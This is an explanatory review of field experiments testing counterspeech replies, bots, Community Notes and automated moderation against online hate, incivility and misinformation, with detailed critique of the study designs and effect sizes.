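# Field evidence on bots, automated replies and prompts meant to reduce online harassment, hate and misinformation

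## What these interventions are and how their effects are measured

Since 2015, researchers and social media companies have tested whether short messages can make people post less abuse, hate speech or misinformation. In a typical test, a user insults a stranger on Twitter, an account the user does not know replies that the insult hurts real people, and researchers count the user's insults over the following weeks. *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) reported an early experiment of this kind on users who had sent someone a racist slur.

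The messages include counterspeech (replies that ask the author of a hateful post, or its readers, to think again), notes under false posts, private reminders to consider whether a story is true, warnings that appear before a user presses "post", and a platform's notices that it has removed a comment. Much of the interest in them comes from unease about relying on removal alone. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues point out in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* that content moderation can suppress valuable speech as well as illicit speech, and may scatter hate speech rather than reduce it. A reply leaves the post up. The case for giving some of the replying to software is that writing replies by hand takes a lot of time and means reading a lot of hate, as Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) note in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*.

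### Four steps, and who carries them out

A person or a program has to find a target, choose a message, deliver it and measure what the target does afterwards. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) describe these steps in detail in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they gathered English-language tweets containing a word from a prepared list, which mixed slurs with neutral terms such as "migrants". A classifier (software that labels text) ranked the tweets by how likely they were to be xenophobic. Team members then read the tweets and kept those that attacked people over their religion, ethnicity, nationality or colour, which left 2,441 tweets and their senders.

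The team randomly assigned each sender to get one of four types of reply or none. The replies were sent within 24 hours of the tweet from six accounts operated by people. To make each account look like it was in regular use, the team had bought it about 900 followers and posted neutral messages from it. After 28 days, they checked whether the original tweet was still up and used the word list and a second classifier to count the sender's new xenophobic tweets.

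These interventions vary widely in how much is automated, and the word "bot" does not reliably show how much. Munger's "bots" were accounts that Munger controlled, and Hangartner and colleagues wrote of a human-controlled "bot". In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, a language model, Meta's Llama 3, wrote the replies in two of the four message groups, but people filtered the targets, checked the tone of the replies and ran the accounts.

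*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a Facebook system that scores comments and hides or deletes the worst of them without human involvement. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers pick out misleading posts and write the notes. An algorithm then decides which notes the public sees, favouring those approved by raters with different rating histories (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*).

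| Study | Finding the target | Wording | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Word list and sentiment ranking, then a check by hand | Standard texts and pictures | People, through six accounts |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Word list and classifier, then a check by hand | Standard texts, with the name of the insulted group filled in | People, through six accounts |
| Bär and colleagues | Word list, then a check by hand | Standard texts or a language model | People, through several accounts |
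| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Classifier | Platform warning after a deletion | Automatic |
| Chuai and colleagues (2024) | Volunteers | Volunteers | Automatic, once the ratings suffice |

Researchers do the hand checks because they cannot determine what a writer means from a word list alone. Munger planned a companion experiment on misogynist harassment but dropped it because too many people used the search terms as endearments for their friends. Bär and colleagues say they could have automated their filter but kept it manual for ethical reasons.

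The three counterspeech experiments in the table test a standard or machine-written message on people whom researchers had carefully selected. A system that chose its own targets would also rebuke some people who were joking or quoting abuse they had received, and the experiments did not test the effects of such mistakes. They also test only a single reply. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, from the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, suggests that AI might also help with deciding whether to respond at all and with handling the aftermath.

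### How researchers isolate the effect of a message

Some users delete their hateful posts without any prompting. Among the users to whom Bär and colleagues sent nothing, 7.13% did so within two weeks. If only 5% of users deleted theirs after receiving a reply, the result would look more like a backfire, meaning that the message itself made things worse. Without that comparison, the reply would look mildly useful.

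Researchers therefore use a control group of users whom they select in the same way but do not message. In a randomized experiment, chance alone decides who gets a message, so any difference between the groups should come from either the message or chance. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5% of the time. Munger, Hangartner, Gennaro and Bär all preregistered their experiments, meaning they filed their hypotheses or planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results.

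A field experiment tests an intervention on a real platform, among people using it as they normally would. Outsiders can run only some kinds. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that large platforms keep their ranking and moderation systems closed to independent researchers and rarely share the experiments they run themselves. But anyone can open an account and reply to a stranger, which probably explains why so much of the evidence concerns public replies on Twitter.

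In the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, the senders of 74 tweets (5.5% of the sample) deleted them after random assignment but before a reply could go out. Dropping these people from the reply groups alone would remove the people quickest to regret their tweets from those groups but leave similar people in the control group. The team therefore used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they received. Gennaro and colleagues instead excluded early deleters from every group, checking whether control users' tweets were still up when a reply would have gone out.

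Intention-to-treat matters more for advertisements and private messages, which many people never see or open. If half of a group sees an advertisement, and it shifts those people's behavior by 4 percentage points, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. A platform would want that figure when deciding whether to run the advertisement, but it understates the effect on the people who see it.

Randomizing is sometimes unethical. For example, leaving a random selection of violent threats online would expose other users to them. In such cases, researchers use a quasi-experiment, in which a rule or event has already sorted people almost at random.

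One such design, called regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Facebook's classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. The system hides comments that score above one threshold, and it deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns their authors. Comments just either side of the higher threshold are nearly alike, so if their authors behave differently afterwards, deletion is the likely cause. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at comments within 0.05 of each threshold and gave the nearest ones the most weight.

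Facebook's score threshold doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted, because user reports can bring down a comment that scores below it and other systems can spare one that scores above it. The analysis therefore has to divide the change in later violations by the change in the share of comments deleted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and that users whose comments score just above it go on to commit 0.05 fewer violations each than those just below. Crossing the threshold changed the outcome for only half the comments, so a deletion prevents 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations. This design covers only borderline comments, not the plainly violent ones far above the threshold. At the higher threshold, it also compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

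The other quasi-experimental design, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in an affected group and an unaffected one. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used it in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* to study users whose posts had received a Community Note. They tracked each user for four weeks before and four weeks after the note appeared. The comparison group was users with similar posts whose proposed notes were never displayed. Each was given a pretend correction date, set at the same post age as when the notes appeared in the corrected group. The estimated effect is the change in the corrected group minus the change in the comparison group. If corrected users go from 20 posts a week to 23 while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is one fewer post a week, even though the corrected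 users are posting more than before.

This all assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the note, which researchers can check only for the period before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that something unobserved may have changed for only one group, a weakness that a well-run randomized experiment does not have.

### What researchers count

The simplest outcome is whether the user deletes the offending post. Bär and colleagues checked whether each post was still up two weeks later, then used a second Twitter service to confirm that the user, not the platform, had removed the missing ones. Deleting a post takes only a click or two and may reflect embarrassment more than a change in attitude, so most teams also count later hateful posts.

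Counts of hateful posts depend heavily on how hate is defined. Gennaro and colleagues counted a tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a listed word and Perspective, Google's scoring tool, gave it at least a 50% probability of severe toxicity. Only 0.6% of their control group's later tweets met that standard. Bär and colleagues used a different classifier on up to 100 recent posts per user, and their control group averaged 9.07 hateful posts. The users and the platform had changed between the two experiments, but the different measures must explain part of a gap that wide, so raw counts from different experiments are not comparable.

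A user who posts less overall will also post less hate, so careful studies report both the number of hateful posts and their share of all posts. Similarly, if a user posts more but the share of false posts stays the same, they will spread more falsehoods.

Toxicity scores can detect tone that a word list misses. Perspective estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and researchers average the scores over a user's posts. Averaging can hide a change confined to a few posts. Misinformation studies usually measure the quality of the news a person shares, typically by rating the trustworthiness of the linked websites. The 2026 study of corrected authors used a GPT model to assess the posts themselves, which also covers falsehoods without links.

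Some outcomes measure what happens to the post and how its audience responds, rather than how its author behaves later. The 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues tracked reposts of the misleading post, which a note could well reduce without making the post's author more careful in future. Gennaro and colleagues counted likes and retweets of the hateful tweet. They set both to zero if the sender had deleted it, so part of any fall in likes double-counts the deletion effect.

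The measured effect can also depend on how long the follow-up lasts. *Don't @ Me* (Munger 2020), a later experiment on partisan incivility, found no significant effect on the first day but some effect over the first week.

Nearly all these measures record behavior. Surveys ask people what they would do, and people tend to describe themselves favorably. Bär and colleagues cite this "intention-behavior gap" as the reason for running a field study, since earlier work had judged counterspeech from language models mainly by survey. Measuring behavior also has limits, because outside researchers can see public posts but not private messages or opinions. A user who stops posting slurs about immigrants may have changed their mind about them, or may only have learned that strangers object.

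### Converting between scales

Studies report effects in different units, which can make the same result look large or small. In a hypothetical experiment where 5% of the control group and 9% of the users who received a reply delete their post, the effect could be reported as an increase of 4 percentage points or of 80%.

The deletion rate rises from 5% to 9%, or by 4 percentage points. Relative to the starting rate this is an 80% increase, which sounds far more impressive, and in odds (deleters divided by non-deleters) it is an 88% increase. The effect in standard deviations (SD) is the difference divided by the usual spread of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). At 5% the spread is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218, so the effect is 0.04 / 0.218, or about 0.18 SD. Of every 100 users contacted, nine delete, but five would have done so anyway, so the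 sender must contact 25 users (1 / 0.04) for each extra deletion.

The SD figure depends on the starting rate. A rise from 50% to 54% is also 4 points, or one extra deletion per 25 contacts, but is only 0.08 SD.

Published results need the same care. In the study by Gennaro and colleagues, the deletion rate was 5.1% in the control group and 8.7% in the groups that received a reply about the minority's perspective. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is one extra deletion for about every 28 users contacted. The method above gives an effect of 0.16 SD, while the paper reports 0.14. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole sample (about 0.26) instead of the control group's reproduces the published number.

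Hangartner and colleagues report an effect of 0.21 standard deviations (SD) for their empathy messages, which they convert to 8.4 percentage points, or one extra deletion for about every 12 users contacted. Those figures imply an SD of 0.40, which means that roughly a fifth of users in the sample deleted their tweet. That rate is probably high partly because the team kept 74 early deletions in the sample. The second effect is one and a half times as large as the first in SD units, but more than twice as large in deletions per user contacted.

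## Who delivers the rebuke: race, status and shared identity of the sender

A rebuke may be more effective when the sender seems to belong to the offender's group or has some standing in it. Munger tested this on Twitter in August and September 2015 by sending the same message from different kinds of accounts.

The idea draws on group norm theory (Sherif and Sherif, 1953), which holds that people learn from their groups which attitudes are acceptable and keep applying those standards when the group is absent. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of counterspeech bots, distinguishes descriptive norms (what is common) from injunctive norms (what is appropriate). A user who sees slurs every day may assume they are both common and appropriate. If a respected member of his own group objects, he has a reason to doubt that they are appropriate, but he learns little about his group's views from an outsider's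 objection.

### One message from four kinds of account

Munger searched for people who had tweeted an anti-black slur directly at another user and kept those who were regularly offensive, meaning that at least 3% of their recent tweets contained a word from a list of swear words and slurs. Only a quarter of ordinary users reached that level. Munger then read their profiles and conversations, kept white men, and removed apparent minors and friends who seemed to be joking with each other. This left 242 men. Munger did not seek their consent or debrief them. The profiles of 158 showed neither a real name nor a photograph of the user, which must have made their race hard to confirm.

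Munger randomly assigned the men to a control group of 51 or to one of four treatment groups of 44 to 50, balancing the groups on anonymity. Each man in the treatment groups received a reply within 24 hours of his tweet. It began "Hey man" and reminded him that such language hurts real people. The accounts that sent the replies had cartoon portraits with the same face and clothes, but some had lighter skin and a typically white name, while others had darker skin and a typically black name. Some accounts had at most 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550, which Munger had bought. Only three men accused the accounts of being bots.

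Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. In the first week, the men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjustment for how often they had used it before. The reduction averaged 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. At two months, Munger could no longer detect a difference.

These are cumulative averages, so the figure for the month includes the first week. Multiplying each by the number of days gives the slurs avoided per man:

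- 0.26 × 7 = 1.8 after one week
- 0.16 × 14 = 2.2 after two weeks
- 0.11 × 30 = 3.3 after a month

More than half of the month's reduction came in the first week. The men used an average of only 0.4 fewer slurs each in the second week, or 0.06 a day, and 1.1 fewer over the remaining 16 days, or 0.07 a day. The daily effect seems to have fallen by about three quarters after the first week and then levelled off, although the later rates are imprecise because the published figures are rounded. A statistically significant average for the month doesn't prove that the men were still using fewer slurs in the fourth week. Across the 50 men in this group, a reduction of 3.3 slurs each comes to 165, somewhat below Munger's estimate of 186.

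Some of the men deleted or lost their accounts during the study, and Munger counted their later slurs as zero. This could have exaggerated the effect of the white, high-follower account, because 18% of the men in its group dropped out this way, compared with 4% in the black, high-follower account's group. But assuming instead that the missing men kept using slurs at their earlier rate lowers the first-week effect only from 0.26 to 0.25.

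The other three kinds of account had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. Munger concludes that race and status strengthen each other's effects, since neither worked alone. The data can't establish this, because the analysis compares each kind of account with the control group rather than with the other kinds, and with about 50 men per group it could easily miss a modest effect. Effects detected in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. Munger had no way to check how many of the men saw the account's follower count. The name and picture were visible as soon as they opened the reply, but they had to click through to the profile to see the number of followers.

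It is also unclear whether 500 followers would suggest the same status today. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on social science, argues that findings about online behavior go out of date fast enough for this to be a major source of error.

### Backfire and angry replies

The rebukes reduced slurs only among anonymous men. Munger had expected them to work best on men who used their real name or photograph, because he thought those men would be more invested in their online communities. Among the 158 anonymous men, the white account with many followers reduced use of the slur by 0.34 a day in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant after a month. Among the 84 men who used their real name or photograph, no account reduced use of the slur, and the black account with few followers increased it by 0.28 a day in the first week.

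This backfire is one of the most striking results, but it comes from very few people. If the groups were balanced, only about 15 of the 84 men heard from that kind of account. An extra 0.28 slurs a day for 15 men is about 29 slurs in a week, and one or two users could have posted that many on their own.

Munger relates the difference to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). It holds that anonymous people think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of a group, which makes them more responsive to the group's norms. But the men chose how much to reveal, so those who hid their names may have differed from the rest in other ways.

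About 30% of the men who received a rebuke answered it, some of them with abuse. One swore at a black account, used the slur against it and then posted another insult. Psychologists call this reactance, meaning that people push back when they feel someone is trying to limit their freedom. Munger suggests that these early outbursts explain why the result was statistically clearer over two weeks than over one. A simpler explanation is that a single week's count is noisier.

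The men were about as likely to reply whichever kind of account rebuked them, and their replies were about as vicious. White accounts received the slur about as often as black ones. Differences in reactance, in the form of open anger, therefore do not explain why the white account with many followers succeeded.

### Addressing people as Democrats or Republicans

In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, Munger sent replies to people who had been uncivil in political arguments on Twitter. The final analysis covers 310 users (147 classed as Democrats and 163 as Republicans), of whom 102 received no reply. This time, Munger varied the message. One version appealed to the feelings of political opponents, another appealed to rules of civil conduct, and a third had no moral content. The first two addressed the user as a member of his or her party.

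Munger reports that the moral messages reduced incivility more than the plain one, but only in the first week. Averaged over all three messages, the reduction that week was about 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 18% fewer uncivil tweets than in the control group.

Three findings limit how useful this result is to a platform. When Munger counted only the most clearly aggressive tweets, the first-week effect shrank and was no longer significant. Among the half of users who had been sending the most uncivil tweets, the replies had almost no effect. Civil tweets also fell in the first week, by about 80% as much as uncivil ones. That drop was not significant, but some users may mostly have tweeted less rather than become more civil.

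Munger expected the two moral appeals to work differently on the two parties, because some psychologists argue that conservatives give more moral weight to authority than liberals do. The expected pattern did not appear. One reason may be that Munger treated everyone who opposed Donald Trump as a Democrat. Judging by the accounts they followed, a third of these users were right of center, and many were probably moderate Republicans whom the replies addressed as Democrats. When Munger excluded the right-leaning users, the appeal to rules significantly reduced incivility among Democrats in the first and second weeks. Munger ran this check after seeing the main results, so it is only weak evidence that a group appeal needs to name the right group.

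The moral messages also mentioned the user's party, and the plain one did not, so their advantage could come from the moral argument, the appeal to party loyalty or both.

### Borrowing the authority of religious leaders

A sender without much standing can also cite someone who has it. Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, tried this with 957 Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. Two thirds of the users were in the Gulf states. In February 2018, an invented user called Mohammed Ahmed, whose profile suggested that he was from the Gulf, sent everyone outside the control group one of five rebukes, assigned at random. One rebuke was plain, and the other four appealed to a shared Arab or religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from elites.

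Only the religious appeal with an endorsement worked. The table gives its effect in four periods that do not overlap, unlike those in Munger's figures for the slur.

| Days after the reply | Fewer anti-Shia tweets per user | Fewer per day | Relative reduction, adjusted for earlier tweets | Fall in anti-Shia share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 60% | 13.6 points |
| 2–7 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 71% | 8.1 points |
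| 8–14 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 52% | 9.1 points |
| 15–30 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 75% | 12.3 points |

The effect shows no sign of fading within the month and is much larger than the one in the racism experiment, which dropped sharply after one week. Testing five messages over four periods gave 20 chances for a fluke, but a fluke would be unlikely to recur for the same message in every period.

The raw counts should still be read with caution. In the last period, the reduction of 6.4 tweets is larger than the 4.9 the average user had posted over the same number of days before the experiment. Part of that reduction reflects a rise of 1.8 in the control group's count. A few very active users can also distort the averages. In the month before the experiment, the median user posted three anti-Shia tweets and the most active posted 350. The relative reductions are more reliable because they adjust for each user's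 earlier count.

By the last period, 162 users had dropped out of the data, mostly because their accounts were gone. Treating the missing accounts as having stopped posting slurs shrinks the estimated reduction to 5.2 tweets, which is still significant. The result also holds when Siegel and Badaan exclude the users contacted on any single day.

The religious appeal and the endorsement worked only in combination. The religious appeal had no significant effect without an endorsement, and neither did the endorsed appeal to Arab identity. Munger had found a similar pattern with race and follower count, where only a sender with both advantages succeeded. Siegel and Badaan, however, got their result from an ordinary account that cited someone else's authority, which would be far easier to copy than an account with high status of its own.

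The plain rebuke had almost no effect on average, but users reacted differently depending on how many of their Twitter friends posted anti-Shia content. When Siegel and Badaan split the sample by this measure, the rebuke cut anti-Shia tweets by 0.88 on the first day among users with fewer such friends and raised them by 0.64 among those with more. Both effects were significant. The endorsed religious appeal reduced such tweets in both halves of the sample, which makes it the safer message where hate is already common.

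This approach may not work everywhere. In Yemen, Syria and Iraq, where sectarian violence was part of daily life, no message had a significant effect in the first two weeks. Siegel and Badaan suggest that criticism on Twitter is too weak to matter in such places, but they also note that the sample was small. The estimated effects of the endorsed religious appeal there were about the same size as in the full sample, but far more uncertain.

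Offline research gives some reason to expect a difference. Sharma (2017), in *Clerical Persuasion and Religious Extremism*, played audio recordings to 2,100 young Sunni and Shia men in Lucknow, an Indian city with a history of sectarian violence. Sharma argues that an appeal against violence from a cleric of one's own group reduces extremism only in groups that do not see themselves as victims, because people who expect to be attacked keep their hostile attitudes as a defense.

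Siegel and Badaan also ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of 500 adults in Lebanon to learn how bystanders might respond. People who received the endorsed religious message rated sectarian tweets about 1.1 points lower than the control group, whose average was 4.4. An appeal to national identity without an endorsement instead raised the ratings by 0.8 points. Neither message significantly changed how willing people said they were to share such tweets.

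### Changed norms or fear of being watched?

Munger explains his results much as Siegel and Badaan explain theirs. They argue that a reply works when it changes what offenders believe their own group accepts. But neither Twitter experiment measured users' beliefs, so the support for this explanation comes from which replies worked.

The main rival explanation is that a reply makes the offender feel watched. Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, lean towards this reading of the racism experiment. They describe the rebuke as a sign that friends or other members of the user's group can see the harassment and are likely to punish it. The result for the white account with 500 followers fits either explanation, because a rebuke from that account is better evidence of what other white men think and also gives the offender more reason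 to worry about being seen.

The results for anonymity count against the rival explanation that users changed their behavior because they felt watched. Men who showed their name or face had the most to lose from public shame, but only the anonymous men improved. In the election experiment, Munger labelled the message without moral content "Public", which suggests that it reminded users that others could see their tweets. If feeling watched were enough, this message should have worked about as well as the moral ones. Users who received any of the replies to anti-Shia tweets would also have known that a stranger had noticed, but four of the five replies had no significant effect overall.

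Other results fit both explanations. The plain rebuke reduced anti-Shia tweets among users whose friends rarely posted them. Those users may have believed that their group disapproved, or they may have had more reason to fear their friends' reactions. Where slurs were common among a user's friends, a stranger's objection was poor evidence that the group disapproved and carried little threat.

Ferrali and Larreguy analyzed an experiment that relied more directly on the threat of punishment. An activist organization in an authoritarian country identified 391 accounts that had harassed 1,020 others, many of them critics of the regime. Ferrali and Larreguy do not name the organization, to protect it from reprisals. For randomly selected harasser–victim pairs, the organization reported the abusive posts to Twitter. It then either replied publicly, condemning the harasser and supporting the victim,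 or sent the victim a private message of support.

The harassers did not change how often they attacked their victims or how toxic their language was. Fear could still explain results elsewhere, because the threat here was empty. Twitter replied that the posts were not harassment, and every harasser stayed active. Ferrali and Larreguy also suspect that many of the accounts were run by government agents, who would have little reason to care what a critic of the regime considers acceptable.

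The public replies may have hurt the people they were meant to help. Engagement from the victims' followers fell by 0.06 standard deviations, and the victims seemed to post slightly less, though not significantly so. Both measures rose after private support, but again not significantly. Ferrali and Larreguy attribute the contrast to fear of retaliation. This possible harm would not show up in a study that measured only the harasser's later behaviour.

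A religious leader's endorsement might also work through simple deference, convincing a believer that slurs are wrong whatever he thinks other believers accept. Siegel and Badaan call their evidence that religious elites signal the group's norms only "suggestive". Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the number of people who object, since several ordinary members should reveal more about a group's norms than one, without having any special authority. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, cites research in which organized counterspeech was effective while individual efforts could increase hate. The norm explanation predicts this result, but a crowd of critics is also more intimidating than a single one. To rule out intimidation, researchers would need to send the same rebuke publicly to some offenders and privately to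 others, which none of these experiments did.

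## What the reply says: empathy, warnings, humor and appreciation

In the racism experiment, Munger kept the words of the rebuke the same and changed the sender. Hangartner and colleagues instead varied the words, using six Twitter accounts that gave no hint of the owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality, so any difference between the groups should come from the text.

The experiment tested three kinds of reply taken from campaigns that nongovernmental organizations already run. The empathy reply pointed to the people the tweet had hurt, with wording such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." The warning reminded the sender that friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous reply was a picture of an animal with a caption suggesting it was time to stop tweeting. Between November 2020 and January 2021, 259 users were in the empathy group,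 269 in the warning group and 284 in the humor group, while 538 received no reply.

### Empathy against warnings and jokes

Only the empathy replies had a consistent effect. These are the three outcomes that moved, out of the six the team examined:

| Outcome for the empathy group | Effect in SD | Effect per user | p | p adjusted for six outcomes | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original tweet | +0.21 | 8.4 points more likely | 0.009 | 0.053 | Yes |
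| Xenophobic tweets over four weeks | −0.10 | 1.3 fewer | 0.056 | 0.112 | No |
| All tweets over four weeks | −0.13 | 91.6 fewer | 0.039 | 0.112 | No |

Here p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. After adjustment for testing six outcomes, no single effect is significant, though the effect on deletion comes very close. A joint test of four outcomes gave stronger support for the empathy message (p = 0.017). But the team ran that test for each of the three messages, and correcting for this would raise p to about 0.05.

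The fall in later hate is less certain than the rise in deletions. Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* reports a fall of about one-third. If the fall of 1.3 tweets per user is a third of the control group's average, that average was about four. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 13, so a small number of users must have posted most of the xenophobic tweets. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 fewer tweets per user to no change.

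Users in the empathy group also tweeted less overall, posting roughly 70 fewer other tweets for each xenophobic tweet they cut. Hangartner and colleagues had planned to test the effect on the share of later tweets that were xenophobic, and that share did not change significantly. The reply may therefore have made people post less without making what they did post any less hateful. The team calls for more research on such "chilling" effects.

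The experiment does not establish that empathy works better than humor or warnings, because the team compared each message with no reply and did not report a test of the messages against each other. With fewer than 300 users per message, the experiment could have missed an effect of humor half as large as that of empathy. The later experiment by Bär and colleagues also did not find the same ranking, since a standard warning worked there and empathy did not.

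### Three ways to ask for empathy

Gennaro and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then tried to find out what kind of empathy reply works best. They wrote three versions:

- **Traditional perspective-taking** asked the sender to imagine belonging to the insulted group and reading the tweet.
- **Analogical perspective-taking** asked the sender to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and said that members of the group must feel the same way.
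- **Perspective-getting** reported that a friend or colleague from the group had received such tweets and that they hurt every time.

A fourth reply acknowledged that the sender was angry, then expressed disapproval of the language. Of the 2,102 users analyzed, 1,093 received one of the perspective replies, 377 received the disapproving reply and 632 received no reply.

After a disapproving reply, 6.6% of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% in the control group and 8.7% after the perspective replies. The difference between the perspective replies and no reply remains significant after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.012), which makes it the firmest result in this line of research. The analogical version had the largest effect, at 0.17 SD compared with about 0.12 for each of the other two, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

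The advantage over plain disapproval is also uncertain. With groups of this size, a gap of 2.1 percentage points would arise by chance about one time in six. Detecting such a gap reliably would take around 2,500 users in each group, more than the entire experiment had. The experiment gives good evidence that a perspective reply works better than no reply, but only a hint that it works better than plain disapproval.

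Perspective-getting is the closest match to the empathy message in the earlier experiment, so testing it was nearly a replication. Its effect on deletion was 0.12 SD, or about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.21 SD and 8.4 points in the earlier experiment. Part of the gap may come from differences in the samples, such as how early deleters were handled. But the first, smaller experiment may also have overestimated the effect, so a campaign using these messages should expect an effect closer to the lower figure.

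The replies did not significantly reduce later hate. Xenophobic tweets made up about 0.3% of later tweets in both the disapproval group and the perspective groups, half the control group's share, but such tweets were so rare that chance could easily explain the difference. The disapproval reply did at least as well here as the perspective replies, which fits poorly with the idea that empathy is what makes the replies work. Users had tweeted less overall in the first experiment, but Gennaro and colleagues found little sign of that in this one.

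### What a deletion reveals

A user might delete a hateful tweet because the reply persuaded or embarrassed them, or because they wanted a stranger to leave them alone. Neither experiment measured attitudes, so the evidence for any of these reasons is indirect.

If a reply persuades someone to see immigrants differently, that person should insult them less often afterward, as well as delete the one insult. The share of xenophobic tweets did not fall significantly in either experiment, so the later tweets are weak evidence of persuasion at best. Face-to-face conversations that use similar techniques have reduced hostile attitudes, but Gennaro and colleagues point out that those conversations are long, and a tweet has room for only a sentence or two.

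The senders' answers also suggest that few felt remorse, or at least that few were willing to express it. Two members of the team read all 418 replies to the counterspeech and classed 13 as apologies, 180 as attacks on the account or restatements of the xenophobic message, and 225 as neutral. None of the four messages provoked noticeably more hostility than the others. Such exchanges can get worse. In an example from *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a study of Reddit conversations, a user answered a mild objection with more hateful content.

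The deletion rates imply that the four messages together caused about 45 users to delete their tweets. Even if every apology came from one of these users, more than two thirds of them deleted the tweet without apologizing.

Embarrassment would explain those silent deletions, but it does not easily explain why the warning in the first experiment failed. That message told users that their friends and family could see what they had written, so it should have been the most embarrassing of the three. Perhaps it failed because many users tweeted under names their families did not know, or because they were not ashamed of their views in front of people who shared them. A reply about a hurt colleague could also be more embarrassing than an abstract reminder about an audience.

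The drop of 91.6 tweets per user in the first experiment looks more like users avoiding attention. A user who feels exposed may delete the tweet and then stay quiet for a while on every subject. But the second, larger experiment did not find this drop, so avoiding attention cannot be the general explanation either.

Gennaro and colleagues suggest that persuasion and social pressure both help explain why senders delete hateful tweets. The pressure can come from other users as well as from the reply. If they stop liking a tweet once someone has objected to it, the sender loses the approval that made it worth posting. The reason hardly matters to a platform that only wants the tweet gone, but it matters a great deal for claims that counterspeech reduces prejudice, because a deletion alone doesn't show that the sender's views changed.

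### Appreciation and other ways to calm an argument

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tested replies meant to calm quarrels between individuals on Reddit, whereas the Twitter replies defended a group that someone had insulted. Between November 2019 and April 2020, software scanned new comments for personal insults and posted replies without a person approving each one. It chose each reply at random from 35 written by people. The analysis covers 23,756 users, of whom 2,708 received a reply.

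Hemphill and colleagues' results do not show that automated replies reduced insults among users as a whole, although they write in the abstract that such replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults. Over the following week, the odds that a user posted another insult were practically the same with a reply as without one (odds ratio 1.013). The average number of insults was 1.14 in the control group and between 1.17 and 1.28 for the seven kinds of reply. The share of comments that were insults did not fall either.

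The claim of success rests on a model of how many insults people posted. It covers 9,229 users, apparently those who insulted someone again during the week. The model multiplies the predicted number of insults by 1.064 if the user received a reply, and by a further 0.987 for each percentage point of insults among the user's comments in the previous month. For a user whose earlier insult share was *x* percent, the reply therefore changes the prediction by a factor of

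1.064 × 0.987^*x*

This equals 1, meaning no effect, when *x* = ln(1.064) / −ln(0.987) = 0.0620 / 0.0131, or about 4.7. Below that point the model predicts more insults after a reply, and above it fewer:

- At an earlier share of 0%, 6% more insults
- At 10%, 7% fewer
- At 20%, 18% fewer

A reply that helps only with the worst offenders could still be useful, because moderators could choose to send it just to them. But the model for the share of insults gives the opposite result. For users whose earlier comments were 10% insults, it predicts a later share of 3.2% with a reply and 2.9% without one. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that frequent insulters may have become less active rather than less hostile. They found no difference in total comments between the two groups, but that comparison could miss a drop among a few heavy users.

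Restricting the count model to people who insulted again also weakens the randomization, because the reply could affect who is in that group. If a reply provoked some normally polite users into one more insult, they would enter the analysis with a count of one and lower the average, making the reply seem to have helped.

This problem bears on the paper's most strongly recommended reply, "Appreciate", which praises something about the discussion while asking for civility, as in "I love this sub when we stay friendly." Among users with no earlier insults, these replies raised the estimated odds of a further insult by 27%, though this result was only marginally significant. The table compares the seven strategies, using predicted changes calculated from the ratios in the paper's count model.

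| Strategy | What the reply does | Average insults in the next week (control: 1.14) | Predicted change at 0% earlier insults | Predicted change at 10% | Advice in the paper's discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | Praises the discussion, asks for civility | 1.24 | +32% | −22% | Use |
| Confront | Scolds | 1.28 | +10% | −22% | May work |
| Avoid | Signals that people should leave the quarrel | 1.24 | −3% | −6% | May work |
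| Meme | Jokes with a picture | 1.17 | −1% | +21% | May work |
| Smooth | Soothes | 1.25 | +33% | +33% | May work |
| Compromise | Looks for middle ground | 1.18 | −12% | −8% | Do not use |
| Apologize | Apologizes for the situation | 1.20 | −2% | 0% | Do not use |

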